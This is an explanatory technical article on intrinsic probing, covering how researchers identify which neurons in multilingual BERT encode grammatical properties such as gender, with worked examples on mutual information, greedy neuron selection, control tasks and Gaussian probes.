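# Finding the neurons that encode a linguistic property with latent-variable probes

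## What it means to locate a property in neurons

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. Simple classifiers can recover grammatical facts from these lists, such as whether a noun is singular or a verb is in the past tense. Intrinsic probing is a method for finding which of these numbers encode a given fact.

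A word's representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes for that word at a given layer, which is one of the network's successive stages of computation. The same word gets a different representation in each sentence. This is necessary to capture grammatical number, because English "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make" but is spelled the same in both. In this branch of research, a neuron is one coordinate of the representation, such as the 217th number in every word's list. In other work, "neuron" means something different, a unit inside the network's feed-forward (MLP) layers.

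The usual test case is multilingual BERT (m-BERT), a model from Google. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, describe it as a 12-layer transformer (the network design behind most current language models) trained on the Wikipedia pages of 104 languages. All the languages share one vocabulary of word pieces, and the input has no marker identifying the language. *An Empirical Study of Factors Affecting Language-Independent Models* (2019) reports that the vocabulary has about 110,000 pieces and that each layer outputs 768 numbers per piece, so m-BERT has 768 neurons per layer in the sense used here.

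BERT is now an old and small model, but much of what we know about grammar inside transformers comes from studying it and its relatives. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of these models and found that 58 per cent of the results came from BERT and its variants.

### Gender as a property to look for

The properties in question are mostly morphosyntactic. Morphosyntactic properties are grammatical categories, such as number, tense, case and gender, that appear in the forms of words and depend partly on sentence structure. Each property has a set of values. For example, the English word "has" takes the value third for person, singular for number and present for tense.

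Grammatical gender is the running example. *Gender*, part of the guidelines of Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates many languages on one scheme, describes gender as usually a lexical feature of nouns, meaning that each noun has its own gender, and an inflectional feature of the words that agree with the noun. Portuguese *casa* (house) is feminine and *livro* (book) is masculine, so a white house is *uma casa branca* and a white book is *um livro branco*. Nouns for women are generally feminine and nouns for men masculine, but for most other nouns gender is unrelated to sex. Portuguese and Arabic have two genders, while Russian and Polish also have a neuter.

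### From whether to where

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's representations. To probe m-BERT for gender, a researcher runs annotated sentences through it, pairs the 768 numbers that represent each word with the word's gender, and trains the probe on those pairs without changing m-BERT. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each gender and converts the sums into probabilities. If it predicts gender well on words outside its training data, the representations encode gender in some form the probe can use.

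In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) gave the name extrinsic probing to work that shows only that a property is predictable from the whole representation. Intrinsic probing also seeks to determine how the representation encodes the property, and in particular which neurons correlate with it. An extrinsic probe could score equally well whether the property is focal, meaning concentrated in a handful of neurons, or dispersed over hundreds.

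The results leaned towards focal encoding, in which information about a property is concentrated in a few neurons. Across 36 languages, about 35 of m-BERT's 768 neurons were enough on average to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a property, and adding more brought diminishing returns. For English tense, a scatter plot of two neurons largely separates past from present.

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, list several uses for knowing which neurons encode a property. A short list of neurons makes the model less opaque. It can also help researchers control the model. Bau and colleagues tried to steer the output of translation systems by altering chosen neurons, and Vig and colleagues traced gender bias through individual neurons in order to reduce it. Linguists and psycholinguists can use the neurons to study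 how models handle grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found two units largely responsible for subject–verb number agreement in an older kind of network, and researchers can ask whether a multilingual model encodes Russian and Portuguese gender in the same neurons. Controlling a model this way depends on the model using what its neurons encode, and, as Graichen and colleagues stress, decoding a feature does not establish that the model uses it.

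*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can predict whether a sentence is grammatical from about 10 selected neurons, 0.01 per cent of those available. Small random subsets also predicted grammaticality, though the selected neurons' advantage grew as the subsets shrank. A small set of neurons can therefore be enough to predict a property without being the only place that encodes it. The selected set is of interest because it outperforms random sets of the same size.

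### Measuring information in bits

Comparing how much of a property different sets of neurons carry requires a measure. Accuracy, the share of words the probe gets right, is misleading when one value of the property is much more common than the rest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their probe reached slightly over 65 per cent accuracy on Latin, averaged over properties, but always guessing the most common value would also have scored 65 per cent.

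The alternative comes from information theory and starts from surprisal. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, the surprisal is −log₂ p, in bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. Entropy is the average surprisal of a property for someone who knows only how common its values are:

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here V is the property and the sum runs over its values v. In the test portion of the Arabic data that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used, 2,842 words were feminine and 3,639 masculine, for an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to that of a fair coin. Bulgarian, with 2,119 feminine, 2,650 masculine and 1,214 neuter words, has an entropy of 1.52 bits.

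Now suppose that one also sees some of the word's neurons. Write C for the chosen subset of neurons and R_C for their values. The uncertainty that remains, on average, is the conditional entropy H(V | R_C), and mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(V; R_C) = H(V) − H(V | R_C)

Neurons unrelated to gender do not reduce its entropy, so their mutual information with gender is 0. If the neurons determine the gender of every word, the mutual information equals H(V). Dividing the mutual information by H(V) gives normalised mutual information (NMI), the share of the uncertainty that the neurons remove. In both Arabic and Bulgarian, an NMI of 0.6 means that the neurons remove 60 per cent of the uncertainty about gender, although the number of bits differs.

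Stańczak and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI) to compare gender across languages. As they added neurons one at a time, NMI rose higher for Arabic and Portuguese than for Russian and Polish, whose curves were also flatter at the start. They took the flatness to mean that gender is more dispersed across neurons in Russian and Polish. It may also partly reflect a harder task, which they mention too. Normalising corrects for the larger entropy of a three-way choice, but the probe still has to separate three classes.

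### Why a probe gives a lower bound

Nobody can compute H(V | R_C) directly, because that requires the true probability p(v | r) of each gender given each possible setting r of the neurons. The probe offers a substitute, its own probability q(v | r). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out what happens when one uses it. Take the surprisal under the probe, and multiply and divide by the true probability inside the logarithm:

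−log₂ q(v | r) = −log₂ p(v | r) + log₂ [ p(v | r) / q(v | r) ]

Then average both sides over words. The left side becomes the probe's cross-entropy. The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy that one wanted. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the probe's probabilities to the true ones, a measure of the probe's error which is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(V) therefore gives

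H(V) − cross-entropy = I(V; R_C) − (average KL divergence)

Researchers can estimate the quantity on the left, which never exceeds the mutual information. A better probe has a smaller divergence, which brings this quantity closer to the mutual information. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe one can find, however complex, and Stańczak and colleagues rank probes by how high their estimates are.

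In practice, the researcher estimates the cross-entropy by averaging the negative log-probabilities that the probe gives to the correct values on held-out words, which were not used in training. The probe can memorise its training words, so its surprisal on those would be too low. Strictly, the bound holds for the average over the whole language, and an estimate from a small held-out sample can be too high by chance. The researcher also has to estimate H(V) from the frequencies in the sample.

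### A small case, and how an estimate falls below zero

This example uses invented numbers. The held-out set has four Portuguese nouns, two feminine and two masculine, so the entropy of gender is 1 bit. One of them, *problema* (problem), is masculine despite its final *-a*, which is more typical of feminine nouns. Two probes read the same neurons and differ only on that word.

| Noun | True gender | Probe A: probability of true gender | Surprisal (bits) | Probe B: probability of true gender | Surprisal (bits) |
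| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| casa (house) | feminine | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| mesa (table) | feminine | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| livro (book) | masculine | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| problema (problem) | masculine | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Average | | | 0.38 | | 1.86 |

Probe A has a cross-entropy of 0.38 bits, so its estimate of the mutual information is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 bits. The NMI is also 0.62 because the entropy is 1 bit. Probe B gets three of the four words right, but its estimate is 1 − 1.86 = −0.86 bits because one confident mistake outweighs everything it gained on the other words.

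True mutual information cannot be negative, since at worst one can ignore the neurons. But the estimate is negative whenever the probe's average divergence is larger than the information in the neurons. A probe that ignored the neurons and answered 50–50 every time would score 0 on these four nouns. A negative NMI therefore means that the probe predicted worse than the gender frequencies alone would have, and is not evidence that the neurons lack information about gender.

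Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, construct a case with two independent, uniform variables, so their true mutual information is zero. The predictor starts out biased towards matches. With two classes, it gives probability 2/3 to a match and 1/3 to a mismatch, though each happens half the time. Its average surprisal is 1.085 bits and the entropy is 1 bit, so the estimate is −0.085 bits.

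Real probes can do far worse. Stańczak and colleagues tested several on random subsets of m-BERT's neurons, including the probe from the 2020 paper, which models the representations for each value as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. That probe's average NMI was −0.15 on subsets of 10 neurons and about −1,067 on all 768, although it tended to be more accurate than the newer probes. Adding a neuron can never reduce the true mutual information, so the fall measures how badly the Gaussian assumption fits some of the coordinates and how much probability the probe puts on wrong values as a result. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already seen their estimates drop as neurons were added, so for each set of neurons they reported the highest estimate that any of its subsets had reached. This is legitimate because the full set must contain at least as much information as any subset.

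NMI depends on the probe as well as on the neurons. Pimentel and colleagues prove, on the mild assumption that no two words in context share exactly the same vector, that m-BERT's representations contain precisely as much information about a property as the original sentences do, because processing cannot add information and a one-to-one mapping loses none. The argument extends to small subsets of neurons. If a single coordinate took a different value for every word in context, it would in principle contain all of that information, though no practical probe could read it. In an actual experiment, good neurons differ from bad ones in how much a particular kind of probe can extract from them with a limited amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell show formally that, as data grow, the estimate from a restricted family of probes converges on the best that this family can do, which may be below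 the true mutual information. An NMI of 0.6 from a linear probe is best read as meaning that a linear reading of those neurons removes 60 per cent of the uncertainty about the property.

### The search and its cost

The task can now take an exact form. Fix a number k, say 50. Among all subsets C containing k of the 768 neurons, find the one for which a probe restricted to C gives the highest total log-probability to the correct values on held-out words:

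maximise Σ log₂ q(vₙ | rₙ restricted to C), over all C with k neurons

The sum runs over the held-out words n. Since H(V) does not depend on the choice of neurons, the best subset by this criterion also has the highest estimated mutual information.

The search is over sets of neurons because scoring neurons one by one can be misleading. The two best single neurons may carry the same information, in which case the second adds nothing. Neurons can also be informative only in combination. Suppose a word is feminine exactly when two neurons have the same sign, and each neuron is positive half the time. Neither neuron alone gives any information about gender, but a probe flexible enough to use the combination can determine gender from the pair.

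Trying every subset is infeasible because there are 2^768 of them, or about 10^231, which Stańczak and colleagues note is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Even considering only subsets of 50 neurons leaves about 10^79. An efficient exact method is also unlikely, since Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that this kind of subset selection is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

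The standard retreat is greedy selection: build the subset one neuron at a time, at each step adding the neuron that helps most. The first step compares 768 single neurons. The second pairs the winner with each of the other 767, and the fiftieth has 719 candidates left. If every candidate set needs its own trained probe, the total is

768 + 767 + … + 719 = 50 × (768 + 719) / 2 = 37,175 probes

Stańczak and colleagues give the number of probes as 37,893, which is the sum over 51 rounds. The 2020 paper's "on the order of 38400" is 50 × 768. The difference doesn't matter, because any of these numbers is too large, even for one property in one language. The 29 pairs of language and property that Stańczak and colleagues studied would require more than a million probes.

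Greedy selection is therefore practical only if one trained probe can score any subset of neurons without retraining. The 2020 Gaussian probe does this by assuming the data follow a Gaussian distribution, and the 2022 method does so by treating the subset as a latent variable during training.

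## Preparing the labelled words

Both the Gaussian probe and the latent-variable probe need a large collection of words, each paired with its representation and the correct value of the property. Researchers build this collection from annotated sentences by standardising the labels, running the sentences through the model and filtering the words. Their choices can change which neurons look important.

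### From a treebank to a set of labels

The sentences come from a treebank, a body of text in which every word has a grammatical annotation. Universal Dependencies treebanks give each word its own line, with properties written in a form such as Gender=Fem|Number=Sing for *casa*. The labels apply to individual occurrences of a word, called tokens, so "read" can be present tense in one sentence and past in the next. The intrinsic probing studies of 2020 and 2022 used version 2.1, which had 102 treebanks in 60 languages. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 version. According to Universal Dependencies (2026), the May 2026 release has about 38 million words.

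The next step converts the labels to the scheme of UniMorph (Universal Morphology), a project that lists the inflected forms of words in tables. UniMorph labels word forms regardless of where they occur. Its designers started from a survey of the world's languages, whereas the Universal Dependencies scheme grew as new treebanks needed new features. The studies use a converter from *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018), which combines 140 pairs of equivalent values with corrections for each language. For instance, Universal Dependencies labels the Spanish word *mandaba* ("commanded") with a single "imperfect" tense, which UniMorph splits into past tense and imperfective aspect. When McCarthy and colleagues looked up the converted labels in UniMorph's own tables, they found 64.13 per cent of them, averaged over languages. The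 missing labels are not necessarily errors, because the tables have gaps. In many languages the tables omit noun gender, so the gender labels for probing come from the treebanks.

Probes also learn from the mistakes and inconsistencies in treebank labels. One treebank labelled the Spanish verb *vas* ("you go") feminine plural because it ends like many feminine plural nouns. An error like this rewards a probe for relying on the ending. The adjective *refrescante* ("refreshing") has the same form in both genders. In one example that McCarthy and colleagues reproduce, the Portuguese annotation marks it as masculine to agree with its noun, while the Spanish annotation omits gender. Comparing gender neurons in the two languages would then mean comparing slightly different tasks, since only the Portuguese data would include adjectives whose gender must be inferred from context.

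### One vector per word

The researcher then runs whole sentences through the model, because a word's representation depends on its context. m-BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces at a time, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had to exclude sentences over that limit, which were only 4 of 419,943. The model outputs a vector for every piece at every layer, but the probe needs one vector per word.

A list of neurons applies only to the layer it came from. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the final layer, as did Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, which applied the latent-variable probe to 43 languages. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, repeated their analysis at layers 2, 7 and 12 to see whether the pattern changed. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing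 of Multilingual BERT Models*, avoided choosing a layer by training their probe on a weighted sum of all layers. This works well for testing whether the model encodes a property but less well for locating it, because the 217th number in the sum mixes the 217th neurons of every layer.

Combining the pieces of a word into one vector is called subword pooling. The choice of method matters little for English, where m-BERT splits only 14.3 per cent of words, but more for Finnish, where it splits 67.3 per cent, according to Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*. They trained probes on m-BERT's sixth layer using either the first or the last piece of each word. Probes that predicted the case of Finnish nouns were 33.0 per cent accurate with the first piece and 90.7 per cent with the last. For the gender of Czech adjectives, the figures were 41.5 and 77.1 per cent.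 This makes sense because Finnish and Czech put most of their grammatical marking at the end of the word. The exception was Arabic case, where the first piece gave slightly higher accuracy.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, like Antverg and Belinkov, averaged the pieces. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* found that taking the first piece was plainly the worst method, with no clear order among the others. But *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that in mT5, another multilingual model, averaging gave 75.28 per cent accuracy, against 82.57 per cent for taking the last piece.

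Averaging can also distort the search for neurons. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 on the last piece of every accusative noun and 0 everywhere else. After averaging, its value is still 2 for a noun that the model keeps whole, but only 0.5 for one that it splits into four. The neuron is equally informative about both nouns, but the signal available to a linear probe is weaker for the noun with more pieces. Some of the apparent difference between languages in how widely the model spreads a property over neurons could therefore come from how often it splits their words.

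### Which words and values to keep

The dataset for a gender probe should contain only words that have a gender. Antverg and Belinkov, for example, would leave out the English word "pizza". If such words were kept and labelled "none", the probe could score well by distinguishing nouns from verbs, and the selected neurons might encode part of speech instead of gender.

Nouns have their own gender, while adjectives take theirs from the noun they agree with. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues pooled all parts of speech, including function words such as articles. Acs and colleagues trained a separate probe for each part of speech. Pooling gives the probe more data, but the neurons it finds may encode the property mainly for the most common part of speech.

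Researchers also drop rare values, because a probe cannot reliably learn them or be tested on them. Stańczak and colleagues discarded values with fewer than 20 occurrences across the training, validation and test data, so a single word repeated 20 times would be enough to keep a value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues required at least 100 different word types for each value in each of the three sets. This removed definiteness in Portuguese, which only articles mark, but also the Spanish future tense, which was merely rare in the treebank. Acs and colleagues required 200 occurrences, which excluded 3 of Finnish's 15 noun cases. Dropping a value makes the task easier and changes the entropy H(V), so NMI figures from studies with different thresholds are not strictly comparable.

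### Words the probe can memorise

McCarthy and colleagues distinguish inflectional features, which vary with context, from lexical features, which are fixed for each word. Noun gender is lexical. The word for "onion", for example, is feminine in every German or Spanish sentence. A probe can therefore predict a noun's gender by identifying the word and reproducing its training label, without finding anything in the representation that corresponds to gender. Greedy selection would then favour neurons that help to identify words. The standard Universal Dependencies splits do not prevent this, because common nouns recur in the training, validation and test sets.

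Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues dealt with the problem by redividing the data by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. *Casa* and its plural *casas* share a lemma, so all their occurrences go into the same set. Memorising the gender of *casa* in training therefore doesn't help a probe on the validation words, and neither do neurons that only identify *casa*. Splitting by word form instead would be weaker, since a probe could train on *casa* and be tested on *casas*. With the lemma split, a probe can still use general cues, such as the final *-a* of many feminine nouns. The split also puts every occurrence of a frequent word, such as an article, into one set, so the three sets can have different proportions of each gender. The study also dropped lemmas with fewer than 20 tokens in their set, which skews the data towards common words.

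The earlier latent-variable study kept the standard splits. Some of the neurons it selected for gender may therefore help the probe recognise particular nouns.

### Measuring memorisation with a control task

A control task measures how much a probe could gain by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word type a random label from the same set of values as the real property, in roughly the same proportions. Every occurrence of the word keeps that label. They train the same kind of probe on these random labels, which it can learn only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

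In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 noun tokens, half are feminine and half masculine, and 900 belong to nouns that also occur in training. The control task assigns each noun a label by coin flip, so every token of *casa* might be labelled "masculine". A probe that memorises every training label gets the 900 familiar tokens right and about half of the other 100 by chance, so the expected ceiling on accuracy is 95 per cent.

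| Probe | Accuracy on real gender | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe C | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Probe D | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

Probe D scores slightly higher on gender, but it does almost as well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar, so its 94 per cent could come largely from memorising each word's label. Probe C's 92 per cent is better evidence that the representation encodes gender.

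Hewitt and Liang found gaps of this kind when they probed ELMo, a language model older than BERT, for part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy to 80.6 per cent and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

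Control tasks need some overlap between training and test words. With a lemma split, almost no test noun has a label the probe could have memorised, so both probes in the example would score about 50 per cent on the control, and selectivity would add no information beyond the real accuracy. For choosing neurons, the lemma split is a more direct remedy because memorising words no longer helps during selection. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on ordinary splits. Antverg and Belinkov used it this way and found that the Gaussian probe memorises more than a linear one.

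Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, so the best possible model only memorises each word's label. The objection is strong for part of speech, number and tense, but weaker for noun gender, where each noun's real label is also fixed.

Another difficulty is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe was the same, so the difference must come from the layers, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone could favour the one that is easiest to memorise from. *Probing via Prompting*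 (2022) also questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, although other experiments in the paper had suggested that it was highly selective.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut a probe might exploit. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random part of speech to each word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a model's chain of reasoning. It assigns random labels by position in the chain, because its probes could exploit position.

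### Unequal values and the majority baseline

When some values of a property are more common than others, accuracy can make a probe look better than it is, even if the probe has memorised nothing. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The Latin probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues only matched this baseline, with an accuracy of about 65 per cent, and its normalised mutual information (NMI) was roughly zero.

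A property with two values shows why accuracy and mutual information differ. If 65 per cent of words have one value and 35 per cent the other, the entropy is 0.93 bits. A probe that ignores the neurons and always gives these two probabilities is right 65 per cent of the time, but its cross-entropy equals the entropy, so its estimated mutual information is 0.

Acs and colleagues limited the imbalance in the data by discarding examples of the common values until no value was more than three times as frequent as another. This keeps the majority baseline for a two-valued property at 75 per cent or below. Accuracy becomes easier to interpret, but the entropy describes the resampled data rather than the language as people write it.

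### Separate words for training, selecting and reporting

The last step in preparing the data is to split the words into three sets. The probe learns its parameters from the training set. Greedy selection needs a second set, because a probe that has memorised its training words would make uninformative neurons look useful on those words. Reporting needs a third, because selection inflates the score on the second. If none of the 768 neurons carried any information and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01 bits, the best-looking neuron would still appear to carry about 0.03 bits. Greedy selection chooses the best-looking neuron 50 times, so the final score on the selection data is too high even if the probe never trained on those words.

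Stańczak and colleagues trained on the training set, holding out 10 per cent of it to decide when to stop training. They selected neurons on the validation set and reported results on the test set. Their NMI figures for selected neurons therefore measure how well the selection carries over to new words.

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues instead write that they selected neurons by the probe's log-likelihood on the test set. They credit this criterion to the 2020 study, which selected on validation data, so "test" may be a slip. If they did use the test set, the list of neurons is still usable, because the probe was not trained on those words or on any other forms of their lemmas. Their main question is how far the lists for different languages overlap, and chance errors in choosing neurons for Russian should not systematically favour the ones chosen for Polish. However, any NMI or accuracy computed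 on the same test words would overestimate how much information the selected neurons carry, and a fair estimate would require new annotated sentences.

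## Ranking neurons without a latent variable

A ranking lists a layer's neurons in order of their estimated importance for a property, and the first k form the chosen subset. Before the latent-variable probe, researchers ranked neurons by reading the weights of a linear probe, by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each value of the property, or by comparing a neuron's average activation (the number it outputs) across values. These methods are simpler, and some are still in use, but each can put the wrong neurons at the top, for different reasons.

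### Reading the weights of a linear probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe and took the size of its weights as a measure of each neuron's importance. The probe has one weight θ for every pair of neuron and value. Training minimises

−Σ log p(vₙ | rₙ) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the probe's surprisal on the training words. The other two terms penalize large weights and together are called the elastic net. The λ₁ (L1) penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which isolates individual neurons. The λ₂ (L2) penalty spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons.

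Suppose two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. With both λs set to 1, putting all the weight on one neuron gives an L1 penalty of 2 and an L2 penalty of 4. Splitting it evenly reduces the L2 penalty to 2 and leaves the L1 penalty unchanged, so the L2 penalty favours the split. Each copy then has a weight of 1 and ranks below a third neuron with a weight of 1.5, even if either copy alone predicts gender better than the third neuron.

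The ranking algorithm of Dalvi and colleagues works as follows:

1. For each value of the property, sort the neurons by absolute weight.
2. Take the top neurons that together hold p per cent of that value's total absolute weight, starting with a very small p.
3. Pool these neurons over all values and append any new ones to the ranking.
4. Increase p and repeat until it reaches 100.

Antverg and Belinkov found that this procedure gives each value an equal share of the places in the ranking. If ten neurons matter for one value and only two for another, the first ten places go to five neurons for each, and three unimportant neurons outrank five important ones. The published rule should be somewhat fairer, since a value whose weight is concentrated in two neurons reaches p per cent with fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov instead average each neuron's absolute weights over the values and sort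 by the result, which worked better in their early experiments.

The choice of penalties directly affects the ranking. Dalvi and colleagues tried 81 combinations on English part-of-speech tagging, with representations from a translation system. Without penalties, the probe was 94.01 per cent accurate. They chose 0.00001 for both λ₁ and λ₂, which gave 93.40 per cent. An L1 penalty alone reduced accuracy to 82.80 per cent at 0.001 and 47.73 per cent at 0.01.

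Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found choosing by hand cumbersome and error-prone, and automated it. They gave each pair of penalties the score

0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_free − A_pen)

A_top is the probe's accuracy when all but the top 20 per cent of neurons are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20 per cent. A_free is the accuracy on all neurons without the penalties, and A_pen is the accuracy with them. The formula therefore favours penalties that separate top from bottom neurons with little loss of accuracy.

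A large accuracy gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons is weaker evidence for a ranking than it looks. The bottom neurons have tiny weights by construction, so a probe that receives only those neurons can do little more than guess, however informative they are. When Dalvi and colleagues tested English parts of speech without retraining the probe, the top 10 per cent of neurons gave 69.8 per cent accuracy and the bottom 10 per cent gave 15.8. When they retrained the probe on each set, the figures were 89.1 and 80.6. The ranking did put better neurons first, but most of the original gap came from the probe's weights.

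Durrani and colleagues used retraining to find how few neurons a probe needs. They joined all 13 layers of an English BERT (counting the embedding layer) into one vector of 9,984 neurons, ranked the neurons, and retrained the probe on the top 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on until accuracy came within half a point of the full vector's. Part-of-speech tagging needed about 400 neurons (95.86 per cent accuracy, against 96.04 with all of them). Predicting detailed syntactic categories, a harder task, needed about 1,500. Selectivity for parts of speech rose from 14.45 to 31.68 points with the smaller set. They interpret this as a sign of less memorisation, which is reasonable, but a probe with 400 inputs has less room to memorise regardless of which neurons are chosen.

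### Why a large weight can belong to an uninformative neuron

Correlation between neurons causes a more basic problem than the choice of penalties does. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a two-input case that applies directly to neurons. Neuron 1 contains the signal plus noise, and neuron 2 contains only the same noise. In the invented numbers below, the signal is +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, the noise is −2, 0 or 2, and all six rows are equally likely.

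| Gender | Noise | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| feminine | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| feminine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| feminine | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| masculine | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| masculine | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| masculine | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Neuron 2 has the same three values for both genders, so its mutual information with gender is zero. Neuron 1 determines the gender only when it is 3 or −3, which happens a third of the time, so it carries 1/3 of a bit. Subtracting one from the other recovers the gender every time, which is the full 1 bit. A linear probe will learn this subtraction and give the neurons weights of equal size and opposite sign, so they tie for first place when ranked by absolute weight.

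Statisticians call an input like neuron 2 a suppressor, because it helps by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming and colleagues derive the best weights for the general case with Gaussian noise. If the noise in the two neurons has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the ratio of the weights is

|w₂| / |w₁| = |c| × s₁ / s₂

The uninformative neuron gets the larger weight whenever this ratio exceeds 1. With the variances in one of their illustrations, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 is just enough to raise the ratio above 1.

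Whether this is an error depends on what the ranking is for. Neuron 2 belongs in any good subset that contains neuron 1, because the pair is worth three times as much as neuron 1 alone. The weight is misleading if someone reads it as evidence that neuron 2 encodes gender, or if the cut-off falls between the two and keeps only neuron 2. Greedy selection avoids keeping neuron 2 alone here, because it takes neuron 1 first and then adds neuron 2.

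A neuron's weight also depends on the scale of its activations. If the activations were ten times as large, the probe could make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight, and the neuron would fall in the ranking without losing any information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues argued that weights are sensitive to correlation, variance and regularisation, so they preferred to select neurons by how well a probe performs with them.

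### One Gaussian for each value

Greedy selection requires scoring subsets of neurons without retraining, which a trained linear probe cannot do properly. Deleting neuron 2 from the example leaves neuron 1 with a weight chosen to cancel noise that is no longer there. In general, predicting gender from some of the neurons requires averaging over the possible values of the missing ones, and a linear probe has no model of those values.

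The Gaussian probe does. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues model the representations of feminine words as one multivariate Gaussian distribution, those of masculine words as another, and so on for each value v. Each Gaussian has a mean vector μ_v, with one entry per neuron, and a covariance matrix Σ_v, whose entry in row i and column j records how neurons i and j vary together. Bayes' rule turns these into a prediction:

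p(v | r) = p(v) N(r; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(r; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

Here N is the Gaussian density, p(v) is how common the value v is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values v′. Because each value has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between two values can be a curve such as an ellipse or a parabola, whereas a linear probe's boundary is always straight.

To see why the probe works on any subset, write a Gaussian vector as

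r = μ + L z

where z is a list of independent standard normal variables and L is a matrix with L Lᵀ = Σ. Now keep only the neurons in a subset C. Their values are r_C = μ_C + L_C z, where L_C contains only the rows of L that belong to C. This has the same form as before, so r_C is also Gaussian. Its mean is μ_C and its covariance is L_C L_Cᵀ, which is the part of Σ whose rows and columns both belong to C. With three neurons, for example, dropping the second gives

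mean (1, 0, 2) → (1, 2)

covariance [4 1 2; 1 3 0; 2 0 5] → [4 2; 2 5]

Deleting the rows and columns for the missing neurons averages over them exactly. It gives the same result as computing the sample mean and covariance of the smaller set from scratch. Greedily selecting 50 neurons still requires scoring 37,175 subsets, but each one takes only a small matrix calculation and a pass over the held-out words. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran all their experiments in under three days on a single graphics processor.

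### The prior and its side effect

The mean and covariance matrix for 768 neurons have 296,064 parameters per value, far too many to estimate from some of the training sets. The Irish set has only 327 feminine words, and a sample covariance matrix computed from fewer words than neurons has no inverse, so the Gaussian density is undefined.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore put a prior on the parameters, a probability distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and use the most probable parameters given both. Their prior is a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice because it leads to exact formulas. With their settings, and leaving out a small correction term, the estimate for a value with N training words and d neurons is

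Σ_v = (Λ₀ + S) / (N + 2d + 4)

S is the sum over words of the squares and cross-products of the neurons' deviations from their means, which equals N times the sample covariance. Λ₀ is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' variances, and adding it to S makes the result invertible. The prior hardly affects the mean because it has the weight of only a hundredth of a word.

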